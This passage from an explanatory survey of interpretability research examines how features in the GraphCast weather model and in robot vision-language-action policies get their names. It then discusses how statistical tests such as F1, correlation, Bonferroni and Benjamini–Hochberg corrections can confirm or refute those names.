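Here *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the eye, *v* the speed of the wind around it, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward push from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. MacMillan and Ouellette used the equation to calculate the wind from the predicted pressure, and for moderate values of γ the result closely matched the predicted wind.

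Altering the feature changes wind and pressure together, as in a real storm, but it is less clear that the feature itself is responsible for this. Eight more layers follow layer 8, and GraphCast processes the altered weather again at each later step, so the rest of the model may restore the balance between wind and pressure after a crude change to the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility but do not resolve it.

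### Could the feature be a detector of strong spin?

The steering experiment does not rule out the paper's own alternative to the name "tropical cyclone", which is a threshold on *vorticity* (how fast the air spins) at middle latitudes. Multiplying a feature has no direct effect where its value is zero, so the experiment changed the forecast mainly inside the hurricane. If the feature stood for spin, increasing it there would strengthen the spin and therefore the hurricane. The balance of forces does not help choose between the two names, because it also holds approximately in other large vortices.

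The F1 score is more useful here. A score of 0.48 means about 2.2 false alarms or missed storm nodes for every correct firing. Since an average map has about four storm nodes, the feature can have at most about nine false alarms among nearly 41,000 nodes. Ordinary mid-latitude storms are present somewhere on most days and cover many nodes, so a feature that fired on all of them could not score this well. The rival description remains possible only if its threshold is much higher, as in "spin as strong as a hurricane's".

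Real weather already contains the inputs needed to test this version:

| Input | "Tropical cyclone" | "Spin as strong as a hurricane's" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or newly formed tropical storm | fires | silent |
| Winter storm with equally strong spin | silent | fires |
| Former hurricane that has become a mid-latitude storm but kept its spin | silent | fires |

Dorian's early days are an example of the first row. Feature 613's weak response then fits the spin name better, although "mature tropical cyclone" would also predict it. The cases in the other two rows would distinguish between those two names. Forty years of ERA5 should contain enough such storms to test this without inventing an atmospheric state.

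Gu and Last also associate feature 3316 in the same dictionary with vorticity near the surface, and feature 2401 with *convection*, the rising of moist air. Feature 3243 could still stand for either of these, because a dictionary can contain several features for the same thing, as the protein features with shared labels showed.

In seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, returning the convection feature to its normal storm-free level reduced the predicted fall in pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same with the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. For comparison features that fire equally often around the globe, the reduction was less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms the comparison features were only about 2% as active as a group of convection features, so returning them to normal changed very little.

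When Gu and Last amplified the two features instead, the predicted storms generally deepened. Amplifying a feature named "tropical cyclone", "convection" or "vorticity" can therefore make a hurricane stronger, and this effect can't show which name is right.

In another experiment, doubling groups of convection or vorticity features raised the activity of feature 3243 during Hurricane Ida by up to 65%. This result doesn't distinguish between the possible names either, because the researchers changed and measured features at the same layer. Feature 3243 could therefore respond only at the next step, after the predicted storm had become stronger.

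The vorticity label also needs testing. Gu and Last assigned it by averaging four weather variables over the places where a feature fires and choosing the one that was most unusual there. They compared the result with shifted maps to rule out chance, and they warn that the labels record only an association. Like checking only a feature's strongest examples, this method leaves out the places where the feature does not fire. Feature 3316 fired only weakly in Typhoon Haishen, although a good detector of low-level spin should have fired strongly in such a rapidly intensifying storm.

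### Blocking and atmospheric rivers

The outlines that MacMillan and Ouellette used also covered *blocking*, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts the usual west-to-east movement of weather. No feature in any of their dictionaries scored above 0.1 for blocking. GraphCast may have no separate representation of it, or may spread the information over many features. The low scores could also result from the definition, which depends on how long the high has lasted, while GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart.

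*Atmospheric rivers*, long, narrow bands of air that carry large amounts of water vapour, gave the opposite result. A single neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, better than one of the SAEs and not far behind the best. MacMillan and Ouellette think this is because rivers coincide closely with moist air. Naming a feature for rivers therefore requires ruling out "moist air" as the better name. They show one winter storm on the US west coast in which feature 1820 followed the movement of water vapour and not just its amount, which is some evidence for the river name. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mathai and others, in which GraphCast features tracked how intense a river was.

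The neuron's good score doesn't show that "atmospheric river" is a good name for it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) looked for directions linked to mid-latitude waves and to humidity in a smaller version of GraphCast. Neuron 464 contributed most to the wave direction on two of three dates, and was the third or fourth largest contributor to the humidity direction on both dates they examined for it.

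### What storm-detection networks respond to

Other networks learn to outline cyclones and rivers directly, so researchers choose the names of their outputs before training, as with the concept bottleneck models. It remains unclear which patterns in the weather produce each output. Radke and colleagues studied this with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the network's score for "cyclone" and divides it among the units of the layer before, then repeats the division until it reaches the input maps. Each unit passes its share back according to this rule:

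relevance of an input = (its contribution ÷ the total contribution of all inputs) × relevance of the unit

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2.

For cyclones, most of the relevance went to small peaks in water vapour and to rotating winds. For atmospheric rivers, it went to long moist bands and eastward winds. Surface pressure received little in either case, although conventional methods often find cyclones by looking for low pressure. An input of zero contributes nothing and so receives no relevance. Because the researchers had rescaled every variable to average zero, the method can't show whether a network uses average conditions. It also can't explain how the network uses the shape of a pattern.

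Radke, Baehr and Rautenhaus (2026), in *Improving on the explanation of patterns learned by artificial neural networks*, used a later method that divides a detection into several patterns the network has learned. They found that a detector of atmospheric rivers also uses the dry air around the river. This may be sensible, since dry air on both sides makes a moist band narrow. But a river that crosses an already humid region has no dry edges, so the detector might miss it. Someone who knew only the name "atmospheric river" would have no reason to expect that.

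### A "heatwave" feature tested on one heatwave

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, introduced KAN-SAE, a different kind of SAE, for a smaller weather model called SONNY. An ordinary SAE applies the same fixed rule to every feature, such as replacing negative values with zero. KAN-SAE learns a separate curve for each feature to convert the input into a value, which could suit weather that changes abruptly at a threshold.

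Cheon reports 975 working features out of 1,024 in KAN-SAE, compared with 566 in an ordinary SAE. The difference is hard to interpret because a feature in the ordinary SAE counts as working if it is ever active, while one in KAN-SAE counts if its learned curve is large enough.

Feature 590 is named after European heatwaves. It is most active over western Europe, and it peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record-breaking heatwave. When Cheon added the feature's direction to the model's activity on five days of that heatwave, the forecast for Europe warmed by up to 1.42 °C on average, with little change elsewhere.

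We would expect all of this from a "warm weather in western Europe" feature. Cheon also found that feature 590 had a correlation of 0.90, over 500 days, with an earlier feature that is active across much of Eurasia. Most of those days can't have been heatwaves, so feature 590 may well vary with ordinary warmth or with the season. An average July day and a mild spell in January would be useful comparisons. Steering the feature on a cool day would show whether it also produces a heatwave's high-pressure pattern or only adds warmth.

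Feature 831 is named as a detector of Typhoon Mangkhut, and its activity peaked within three degrees of the storm's centre. In the abstract, Cheon writes that steering confirmed that a feature tracks typhoons, but all the steering experiments in the paper use the heatwave feature. The evidence for the typhoon name is where and when the feature is active.

### Updating a model where chosen features fire

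Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, used SAE features to decide where to correct a weather model. Their method, TaCT, is meant to improve typhoon forecasts without harming forecasts of ordinary weather. They applied it to Baguan, a model from Alibaba, as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 15,360 features on one layer of the model.
2. For 438 typhoon cases, calculate which small changes to the features would most reduce the forecast error, and select the features that need the largest changes.
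3. Add a small set of new parameters to the model and train them, but let them act only where at least one selected feature exceeds its threshold.

The correction at each location is

Δ**h** = *G* × *f*(**h**)

where **h** is the model's activity, *f* is the new part of the network, and *G* is 1 if a selected feature is above its threshold and 0 otherwise.

The correction reduced the average error in the typhoons' central pressure from 94.0 to 86.5 pascals. The error was 93.9 pascals with randomly chosen features and 91.4 with the new parameters acting everywhere, so the choice of features matters. The names did not affect that choice, because a language model wrote them afterwards.

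Ren and colleagues published names for six features, three of which they had selected for the correction.

| Name | Selected | Share of typhoon cases in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Polar vortex edge filamentation | yes | 62% |
| Ocean–land teleconnection pattern | no | 56% |
| Transient waves | yes | 53% |
| Tropical cyclone barotropic core | yes | 50% |
| Solar radiation | no | 40% |
| Double-jet waveguide pattern | no | 0.2% |

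A feature named after the edge of the polar vortex, a circulation of air high above the pole, fired in more typhoon cases than the one named after the core of a tropical cyclone. The polar vortex name may be wrong, or that feature may have fired far from the typhoon on the same day. The table would be more informative if it also showed how often each feature fired without a typhoon. The instructions to the language model may have contributed to the odd names. The model was asked for three possible phenomena for every feature, and it had to name a phenomenon even when it gave the lowest confidence rating, which was for evidence that hardly matched.

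Ren and colleagues present the named features as a way to build trust in the corrected model. The correction acts on typhoons, but it also acts wherever the "transient waves" feature is above its threshold, and they describe those waves as part of the everyday weather of the middle and high latitudes. A forecaster who saw "tropical cyclone barotropic core" on the list of features might wrongly assume that the correction acts only on typhoons.

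## Robot policies: a "grasp" feature or a memory of one scene

MacMillan and Ouellette could compare their altered forecasts with physical laws. When a model controls a robot, researchers can compare a feature's name with what the robot does. They have named features in these models after skills such as grasping and carrying, and have changed some of them while a robot arm, usually simulated, carried out a task. A few names fit the results well, but many other features may represent one scene or one set of positions instead of a skill.

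### From an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the white mug on the plate", and its output moves a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model that already links pictures and words, then train it on recordings of robots at work. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) defines an *episode* as one attempt at a task. The model receives a new image at each step of the episode. Each layer then computes a separate set of numbers for every *token*, which can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the upcoming action.

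Most of the studies below use π0.5 or OpenVLA. In π0.5, a vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the *action expert*, turns the result into 50 movements at a time. OpenVLA has a single language model, which produces each movement as seven values, each chosen from 256 levels.

When a robot picks up a mug, the output at any one step is a small change in the arm's position and grip. A researcher who wants to test the name "grasp" therefore has to run the whole task. The result can be hard to interpret, because a robot that drops the mug may have lost its ability to grasp or may be malfunctioning.

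### Grasping a chess piece, a lid or anything at all

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on both models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They averaged activity over all the tokens at each step, so each feature has one value per step. They used 1,693 episodes of 40 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and 2,000 episodes of 1,545 tasks from DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots in many different places.

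They named features by comparing each one's value over time with the video. Several DROID features respond to grasping, but they differ in how widely they fire:

| Feature | When it is most active | Where else it fires |
|---|---|---|
| F322 | The robot grasps chess pieces in one office | More weakly on chess boards in other places |
| F1381 | The robot grasps a lid | On metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes |
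| F399 | The gripper closes on an object or puts it down | Across many scenes and tasks |

Someone who watched only a chess episode could reasonably call F322 a "grasp" feature. That name would fit F399 much better, although F399 also fires when the robot puts things down.

The name "lid grasp" for F1381 has problems too. The feature fired in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid", a recall of 0.86. It also fired in 336 other episodes. Some of these involve lids, such as one where the robot had to open a pot, but the paper does not give the number. If none did, the feature's precision would be only 0.26. Once active, the feature stayed on for an average of 99% of the episode, much longer than a grasp normally takes. "Lid in view" may therefore be a better name. An episode where a covered pot stands on the table while the robot picks up something else would help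 to decide between the two names.

Another feature, F586, is named "pinch grasp". It fires when the robot holds thin things such as towels, sugar packets and the edges of plates, and about half as strongly when it holds cans or blocks. Swann and colleagues suggest that it tracks how far the gripper is open. If so, it should also fire when the gripper closes on nothing, which may happen in some of the 250 failed episodes in the DROID sample.

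### Coverage and onsets in four episodes

Swann and colleagues could not inspect thousands of features by eye, so they calculated four measures for each. *Episode coverage* is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once. An *onset* occurs when the feature switches on by rising above 0.1. The feature stays on until its value returns to zero, so falling below 0.1 without reaching zero does not allow a second onset. The *mean onset count* is the average number of onsets per episode, counting only episodes where the feature is active.

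The table gives the values of two invented features in four episodes of six steps each.

| Episode | Feature A | Onsets | Feature B | Onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 2 | 0, 0.4, 0.05, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.4, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1 |

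Feature A is active in three of the four episodes, so its coverage is 0.75. Its mean onset count is (2 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2. Episode 2 has only one onset because the value fell only to 0.05, not to zero. Feature B has a coverage of 0.25 and a mean onset count of 1. Feature A's activity is consistent with a response to a repeated event such as a grasp, whereas feature B could be a memory of episode 4.

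The other two measures are the average peak value and the *relative run length*, which is the average length of an active stretch as a share of the episode. The relative run length is about 0.28 for feature A and 1 for feature B.

### A classifier for "memorised"

Swann and colleagues call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes, and *memorised* if it is tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. For each dataset, they labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and fitted a formula that predicts the label from the four measures. For LIBERO it is

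P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*r*)

where *o* is the mean onset count, *c* the coverage, *a* the average peak and *r* the relative run length. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Feature A in the example gets 0.75 and feature B gets 0.15.

By this method, nearly all the features are memorised:

| Model and data | Share memorised in one layer | Share across all layers tested |
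|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 94.9% | 89.2% |

For π0.5 on LIBERO, the first figure leaves Swann and colleagues with 32 general features out of 2,044.

The formula itself accounts for some of these high shares. A feature that switches on exactly once in every LIBERO episode has an onset count of 1 and a coverage of 1. These two measures and the constant add up to −0.51, which gives a probability of about 0.38. The other two measures usually change this only slightly, so the feature would count as memorised even though it is active in every episode.

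A real example is F1939, which fires only in the first 20 steps of an episode, in 73% of LIBERO episodes and regardless of the task. It probably responds to the arm's starting position. The formula gives it a probability of about 0.27. The lid feature also comes out as memorised, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably misses general features of this kind. (F1939 has an average peak of only 0.037, so under the 0.1 rule it should rarely switch on at all. The published onset counts seem to follow a slightly different rule.)

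The classifier agreed with all 30 hand labels for LIBERO and 29 of 30 for DROID on features held out from fitting. But the labellers had consulted onset counts and coverage, two of the measures the classifier uses, and had excluded ambiguous features. The high agreement therefore mainly shows that the classifier reproduces the labellers' rule on clear cases.

Swann and colleagues advise readers to compare the shares between datasets instead of relying on the absolute figures. They conclude that training on more varied data produces more general features. However, DROID has its own formula:

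P(general) = σ(−1.78 + 0.74*o* + 2.36*c* + 0.35*a* − 1.04*r*)

A feature that switches on briefly once in every episode scores about 0.79 with this formula, so it counts as general in DROID and memorised in LIBERO. Some of the difference between the datasets may come from the change of formula. Applying both formulas to both datasets would show how much.

The name "memorised" also needs testing. A feature for a rare object would have low coverage even if it responded to that object in any scene. To show that a feature stands for one scene, researchers would have to put the same objects in a different room, or different objects in the same room, and see which change turns the feature off.

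*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures but divides general features into those that describe the present situation and those that predict what comes next. A "grasp" feature could be either, just as a cyclone feature in GraphCast could track where the storm is or where it will be six hours later.

### Hovering over the soup

Swann and colleagues steered two general features by adding each one's direction to π0.5's activity from the tenth step onwards. F128, named "pre-grasp alignment", is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to pick up. With this feature raised, the robot moved to the object and hovered above it without picking it up. This happened in all three tasks tested, including one that required putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket.

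F1902 is named "transport" because it is active while the robot carries an object. When the researchers raised the feature's value, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, again in three tasks. In the soup task, the robot pushed the basket out of the way. The robot was not carrying anything, so "go to the destination" describes the result better than "transport". "Go to the destination" also fits the feature's normal behaviour, since its value rises steadily as the gripper approaches the destination.

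Apart from these successes, many features with clear names had weak or unpredictable effects. Raising memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to reproduce a memorised movement.

Steering in PaliGemma's last layer had no effect on the arm. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that π0.5 discards that layer's output, so the action expert never receives it.

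### Task A's movement in task B's scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened on whole layers instead of single features. They recorded a model's activity during task A, then started task B in a different scene and overwrote the model's activity at each step with the recording. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, π0.5's movement was closer to task A's than to task B's. It completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes. The robot reached for the places where task A's objects had been, although those objects were not in the new scene.

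An earlier version of the paper and the current one both report 99.6%, but the current one explains that this figure excludes episodes in which the movement resembled both tasks about equally. With those episodes included, the rates for π0.5 and two other models range from 52.8% to 99.6%.

Results on language changed much more. In the earlier version, π0.5 succeeded without an instruction in 80.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that share one scene. Grant and colleagues stated in a shorter conference version that vision "completely dominates". But in the current version, the success rate on LIBERO-Goal is 5.8% without an instruction and 92.6% with the correct one. The model therefore needs its instruction when the scene doesn't show which task to do. It may still not understand the instruction well, since it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes after being told not to.

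The versions also differ on ACT, a small policy that has no language model and turns camera images directly into movements of two arms. The earlier version listed ACT among the models that failed when activity from another task was injected. The current version reports that the injection did not change ACT's output, so the ACT result provides no evidence about transferring movements between tasks.

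Grant and colleagues also injected random activity of the same strength into π0.5. The movement was then closer to task A's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce task A's movement.

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting activity recorded during a block-stacking task made the robot follow the block-stacking movement in 26 of 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it followed the recorded task in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, it followed the other task in none of 49 trials. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm. With injection, the robot went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

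However, the experiment injected the activity into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Overwriting everything there is close to replaying the recorded motor commands, which would take the arm to the old position regardless of how the rest of the model represents objects. Without the injection, the same robot went to the object's new position. The experiment therefore shows that the late activity is tied to positions, but not that the whole policy is. Earlier studies cited by Grant and colleagues give better evidence about whole policies, since they found that moving objects slightly could reduce a model's success rate from 97% to 0%.

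### Does "put the soup in the basket" mean a task or a path?

Suppose a feature in one of those late layers fires whenever the robot puts the soup in the basket. If the soup and the basket are always in the same places, "put the soup in the basket" and "reach this point, close the gripper and move to that point" both fit every episode. Grant and colleagues' results favour the second description for late activity in the action expert. Someone who relied on the first might expect the feature to fire wherever the soup was, and raising its activation to make the robot look for the soup.

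Even "this point" could mean either a fixed position in the workspace or a position relative to the rest of the scene, such as the edge of the table. Grant and colleagues point out that moving the entire scene would distinguish between the two, but they did not try it.

A name that describes a goal may be more accurate in PaliGemma than in the action expert. Researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction at PaliGemma's layer 2, calculated from the difference between its activity on the real instruction and on the filler. π0.5 then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 when they added a random direction instead. "Put the soup in the basket" could therefore be a good name for a direction in PaliGemma and a misleading one for a feature in the action expert, even if both were active in the same episodes.

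### Reading a name from the model's vocabulary

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, name internal directions without looking at the robot's behaviour. Their method uses the fact that a VLA still contains a language model, which represents every word in its vocabulary as a vector. Each layer also has a *feed-forward* part, in which every neuron adds a fixed vector **w** to the layer's activity, multiplied by the neuron's own value. This vector has the same length as the word vectors, so a researcher can compare the two:

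score of a word = **w** · **e**

where **e** is the vector for that word. If the highest scores belong to "fast", "quick" and "rapid", the neuron gets a name such as "speed".

They found groups of neurons for speed and direction in OpenVLA and in π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Changing these neurons' values altered the robot's behaviour in LIBERO and on a physical UR5 arm.

The names do not depend on episodes, so a neuron cannot get the name "grasp" just because it was active in one grasping scene. But the method assumes that a vector close to a word has an effect related to that word's meaning. This is plausible in a language model, whose output is words, but training a VLA on robot data may have given the vector an effect on movement that doesn't match the word.

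Jin and colleagues tested the method with colours on a real robot controlled by π0.5. The robot faced groups of red and yellow chips and received the instruction "Approach the chips." The researchers selected six vectors close to words such as "red" and "crimson", and six close to words such as "yellow" and "golden". Strengthening either set did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The experiment had only ten trials per condition and used a single strength, so it gives some reason to doubt colour names in π0.5 but little evidence about names for speed.

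Grant and colleagues used a similar method to sort PaliGemma's neurons by the kinds of words they were associated with. The share associated with verbs of motion, such as "pick" and "push", rose from 26% in the first layer to 40% in the last. They interpret this as a shift from what the model sees to what it should do. But π0.5 discards the last layer's output, so the 6,606 "motion" neurons in that layer cannot affect how the arm moves. The labels might reflect something the model learned in training, but they do not describe how it controls the robot.

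### Tying features to moments in the motion

Jin and colleagues' own method starts with the movement instead of the vocabulary:

1. For each episode, they find the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between the points stay close to the whole path. These points tend to fall where the movement changes, for example where the arm stops above a mug and starts to descend.
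2. Within each task, they group similar moments according to the camera images, the state of the arm and how much of the episode has passed. They keep groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.
3. They score each feature by how well its values in the five steps before and after these moments match a brief peak, a switch from off to on, or a switch from on to off.

The moments are chosen without using the feature's values, so a match is more informative than one found by searching the video for something that happens at each peak. The scoring also subtracts the feature's average value around each moment, so a feature that stays equally active throughout an episode, like the invented feature B, scores close to zero.

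Jin and colleagues then set high-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the robot completed its task. They compared these features with others chosen in simpler ways. The table shows the results for the last layer of OpenVLA and of π0.5's action expert.

| Feature set to zero | Success, OpenVLA | Success, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Best match to the moments | 48.8% | 15.2% |
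| Most active near the moments | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active overall | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Random | 68.7% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen because they matched the timing of the movement mattered more than features chosen by how active they were. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any very active feature made the robot fail. Such a failure is poor evidence for a name like "grasp", because removing a feature that every movement depends on would have the same effect. In PaliGemma, removing single features barely changed the success rate. Grant and colleagues similarly found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

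Jin and colleagues also tested whether features matter mainly in the task containing the moment used to select them. For each model, they chose 30 features this way and suppressed each one in its own task and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. A name such as "release the mug" would therefore be too specific for a typical feature. "Release" could still be right, but so could a name for something more general that the robot needs for many movements.

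Measuring the movement gives more detail than counting successes. Amplifying one feature by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual, and it still completed the task. The event-based ranking had selected this feature. In a similar task, amplifying a randomly chosen feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, so the higher lift may not be enough reason to name the first feature "lift".

They tested another feature with an instruction unrelated to lifting. Amplifying it had raised the bowl by an extra 0.9 cm under the normal instruction, but it did not increase the lift under the unrelated one. The feature can apparently adjust a lift that is already part of the robot's movement, but it does not make the robot start one.

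Features also vary between dictionaries. When Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs from different starting points, at most two of the five highest-ranked features in one had a match among the top five in another. Swann and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared the most active features in one episode across several dictionaries, but they judged similarity by the features' patterns of activity over time.

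Jin and colleagues use a language model to write a short phrase for each group of moments, but do not treat these phrases as names for the features. Their method can show that a feature switches on when the gripper closes, but not whether it responds to the closed gripper, the object in it or the view from the wrist camera. Cases where an object slips out of a closed gripper would help separate these possibilities, but the method selects slips as events only if they change the gripper's path.

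## How to test a name and try to refute it

A test of a name is worth running only if a wrong name could fail it. Steering GraphCast's cyclone feature was not such a test, because a feature for strong spin would also have strengthened the hurricane. Many of the scores researchers use to compare names with data have a similar weakness, and some hardly change when half the labels are wrong.

### Which scores fall when the labels are wrong

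Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures of how well a name fits by taking units with a good name and damaging the list of inputs to which it applies. They did this in two ways:

- In the *missing labels test*, they deleted about half of the positive labels at random. The damaged list resembles a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- In the *extra labels test*, they added false labels to random inputs until the list had about twice as many positive labels. This resembles a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

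A reliable measure should fall in both tests. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated units that matched their names perfectly. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, intersection over union and F1. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

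The table gives the share of real units for which some of the measures fell. It swaps the paper's terms "precision" and "recall" to match the definitions given earlier.

| Measure | Fell with labels missing | Fell with labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
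| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Difference in average value | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

Adding labels never lowered precision, because every input that activated the unit and showed the named thing still did so afterwards. A check on the strongest examples measures only precision, so it can't detect the added labels either. Adding random inputs to the strongest ones does not solve the problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones, correlation failed, although it passes on a full dataset. If one input in a thousand shows the named thing, 25 random inputs will probably include none, so the sample can't reveal that the unit fails to respond to most inputs that show it.

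Brixi and colleagues found Evo 2's prophage feature by the difference between its average value in labeled prophages and its average elsewhere. If half the prophage labels were removed at random, the average over the remaining ones would stay about the same, and the average elsewhere would hardly rise as long as prophages are rare. A large difference is therefore compatible with a feature that responds to much more than prophages.

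Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a name fits a feature because most named things are rare. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 50 images out of 100,000 that show a volcano. Adding 50 false positives lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They scored each measure on how consistently it ranked correct names above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.67 for precision. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, but they have some reservations about it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average value.

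Measuring correlation requires expensive labels from across the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues used an image-text model to choose which images people should label, but there may be no equivalent for proteins or weather. In that case, their crowdsourcing study suggests choosing inputs by the unit's own values, which worked less well than using the image-text model but much better than choosing at random.

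### Four million comparisons

Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 features with 400 concepts and accepts a match when a result at least as strong would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If no feature tracks any concept, about 200,000 of the 4,000,000 comparisons will still pass, an average of 20 false names per feature.

In a well-known demonstration of this problem from 2009, brain researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found points in its brain whose signal appeared to follow the emotions in the pictures. *Go Figure* (2025) explains that the study's message was to correct for the number of comparisons, but that people often misquote it as proof that brain scans are unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. Without that correction, several directions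 in the model's activity correlated at the 5% level with whether a film review was positive or negative.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A match then counts only if the probability of one that strong arising by chance is below 0.05 ÷ 4,000,000, or about one in 80 million. This keeps the chance of any false match to at most 5%, but it rejects many real matches that are weak.

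The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted matches that are false. It sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k*-th smallest probability ≤ 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*

It then accepts the first *k* matches. If 1,000 of the 4,000,000 pairs were real and very strong, the method would accept about 1,053 pairs, and about 53 of those would be false.

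Testing on held-out data also removes chance matches, though how many depends on what the researcher tests again:

| Procedure | Expected chance matches if no feature tracks any concept |
|---|---|
| Test all pairs once at the 5% level | 200,000 |
| Test the pairs that passed again at 5% on new data | 10,000 |
| Choose one name per feature, then test it at 5% on new data | 500 |
| Choose one name per feature, then test it on new data with Bonferroni's correction for 10,000 tests | at most 0.05 |

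These numbers hold only if the new data are independent of the old. Two maps of the same storm are not independent, and neither are two proteins from the same family. The researcher should therefore keep each storm or protein family entirely on one side of the split.

Correcting for multiple comparisons only addresses matches that arise by chance. With a million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.01 passes even a Bonferroni correction for 4,000,000 pairs, although it accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in the feature's value. A match can also be strong and real without being evidence of learning. In the random language model, a simple probe predicted the tone of reviews better than chance, probably because the network's activity still depended on the words in each review.

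### How far off a score can be

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured score can be from the true one. If someone compares a feature with |*C*| names, then with probability 1 − δ all the scores are within this margin:

√[ln(2|*C*| ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*]

For precision, *n* is the number of inputs on which the feature fires. For recall, it is the number of inputs that show the named thing, so even a huge dataset can give a poor estimate of recall if that thing is rare.

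With 1,000 firings and δ at 0.05, the margin for precision is 0.043 when testing one name and 0.070 when testing 400. Boltz-1's "HRD histidine" feature fired on only 17 residues, which gives a margin of 0.33 even for a single name, so its precision of 0.53 could be from 0.20 to 0.86. The formula is cautious, and other methods would give a narrower range, but related proteins are not independent examples, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

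Yan and colleagues also prove that the true score of the name chosen this way is at most two margins below that of the best name on the list. The guarantee covers only names on the list and inputs from the same source as the dataset. If "strong spin" is not on the list, a feature that responds to strong spin could be wrongly named "tropical cyclone" even though the guarantee holds.

To test whether a name depends on the particular images in a dataset, they made 100 new datasets by drawing images from it at random, with repeats allowed, and named each neuron again for each one. The table shows how often, on average, a neuron received its most common name.

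| Naming method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

For ConvNeXt, covering 90% of the runs took about seven Network Dissection names per neuron. Yan and colleagues therefore propose publishing a set of names instead of one. Their formula for the probability that the set includes the right name treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. It also assumes that the right name is on the list and has a clear lead. Resampling cannot distinguish between rival names that fit every image in the original dataset equally well.

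### What each control can refute

A name such as "hurricane feature" combines several claims, and each of the usual controls tests only one of them.

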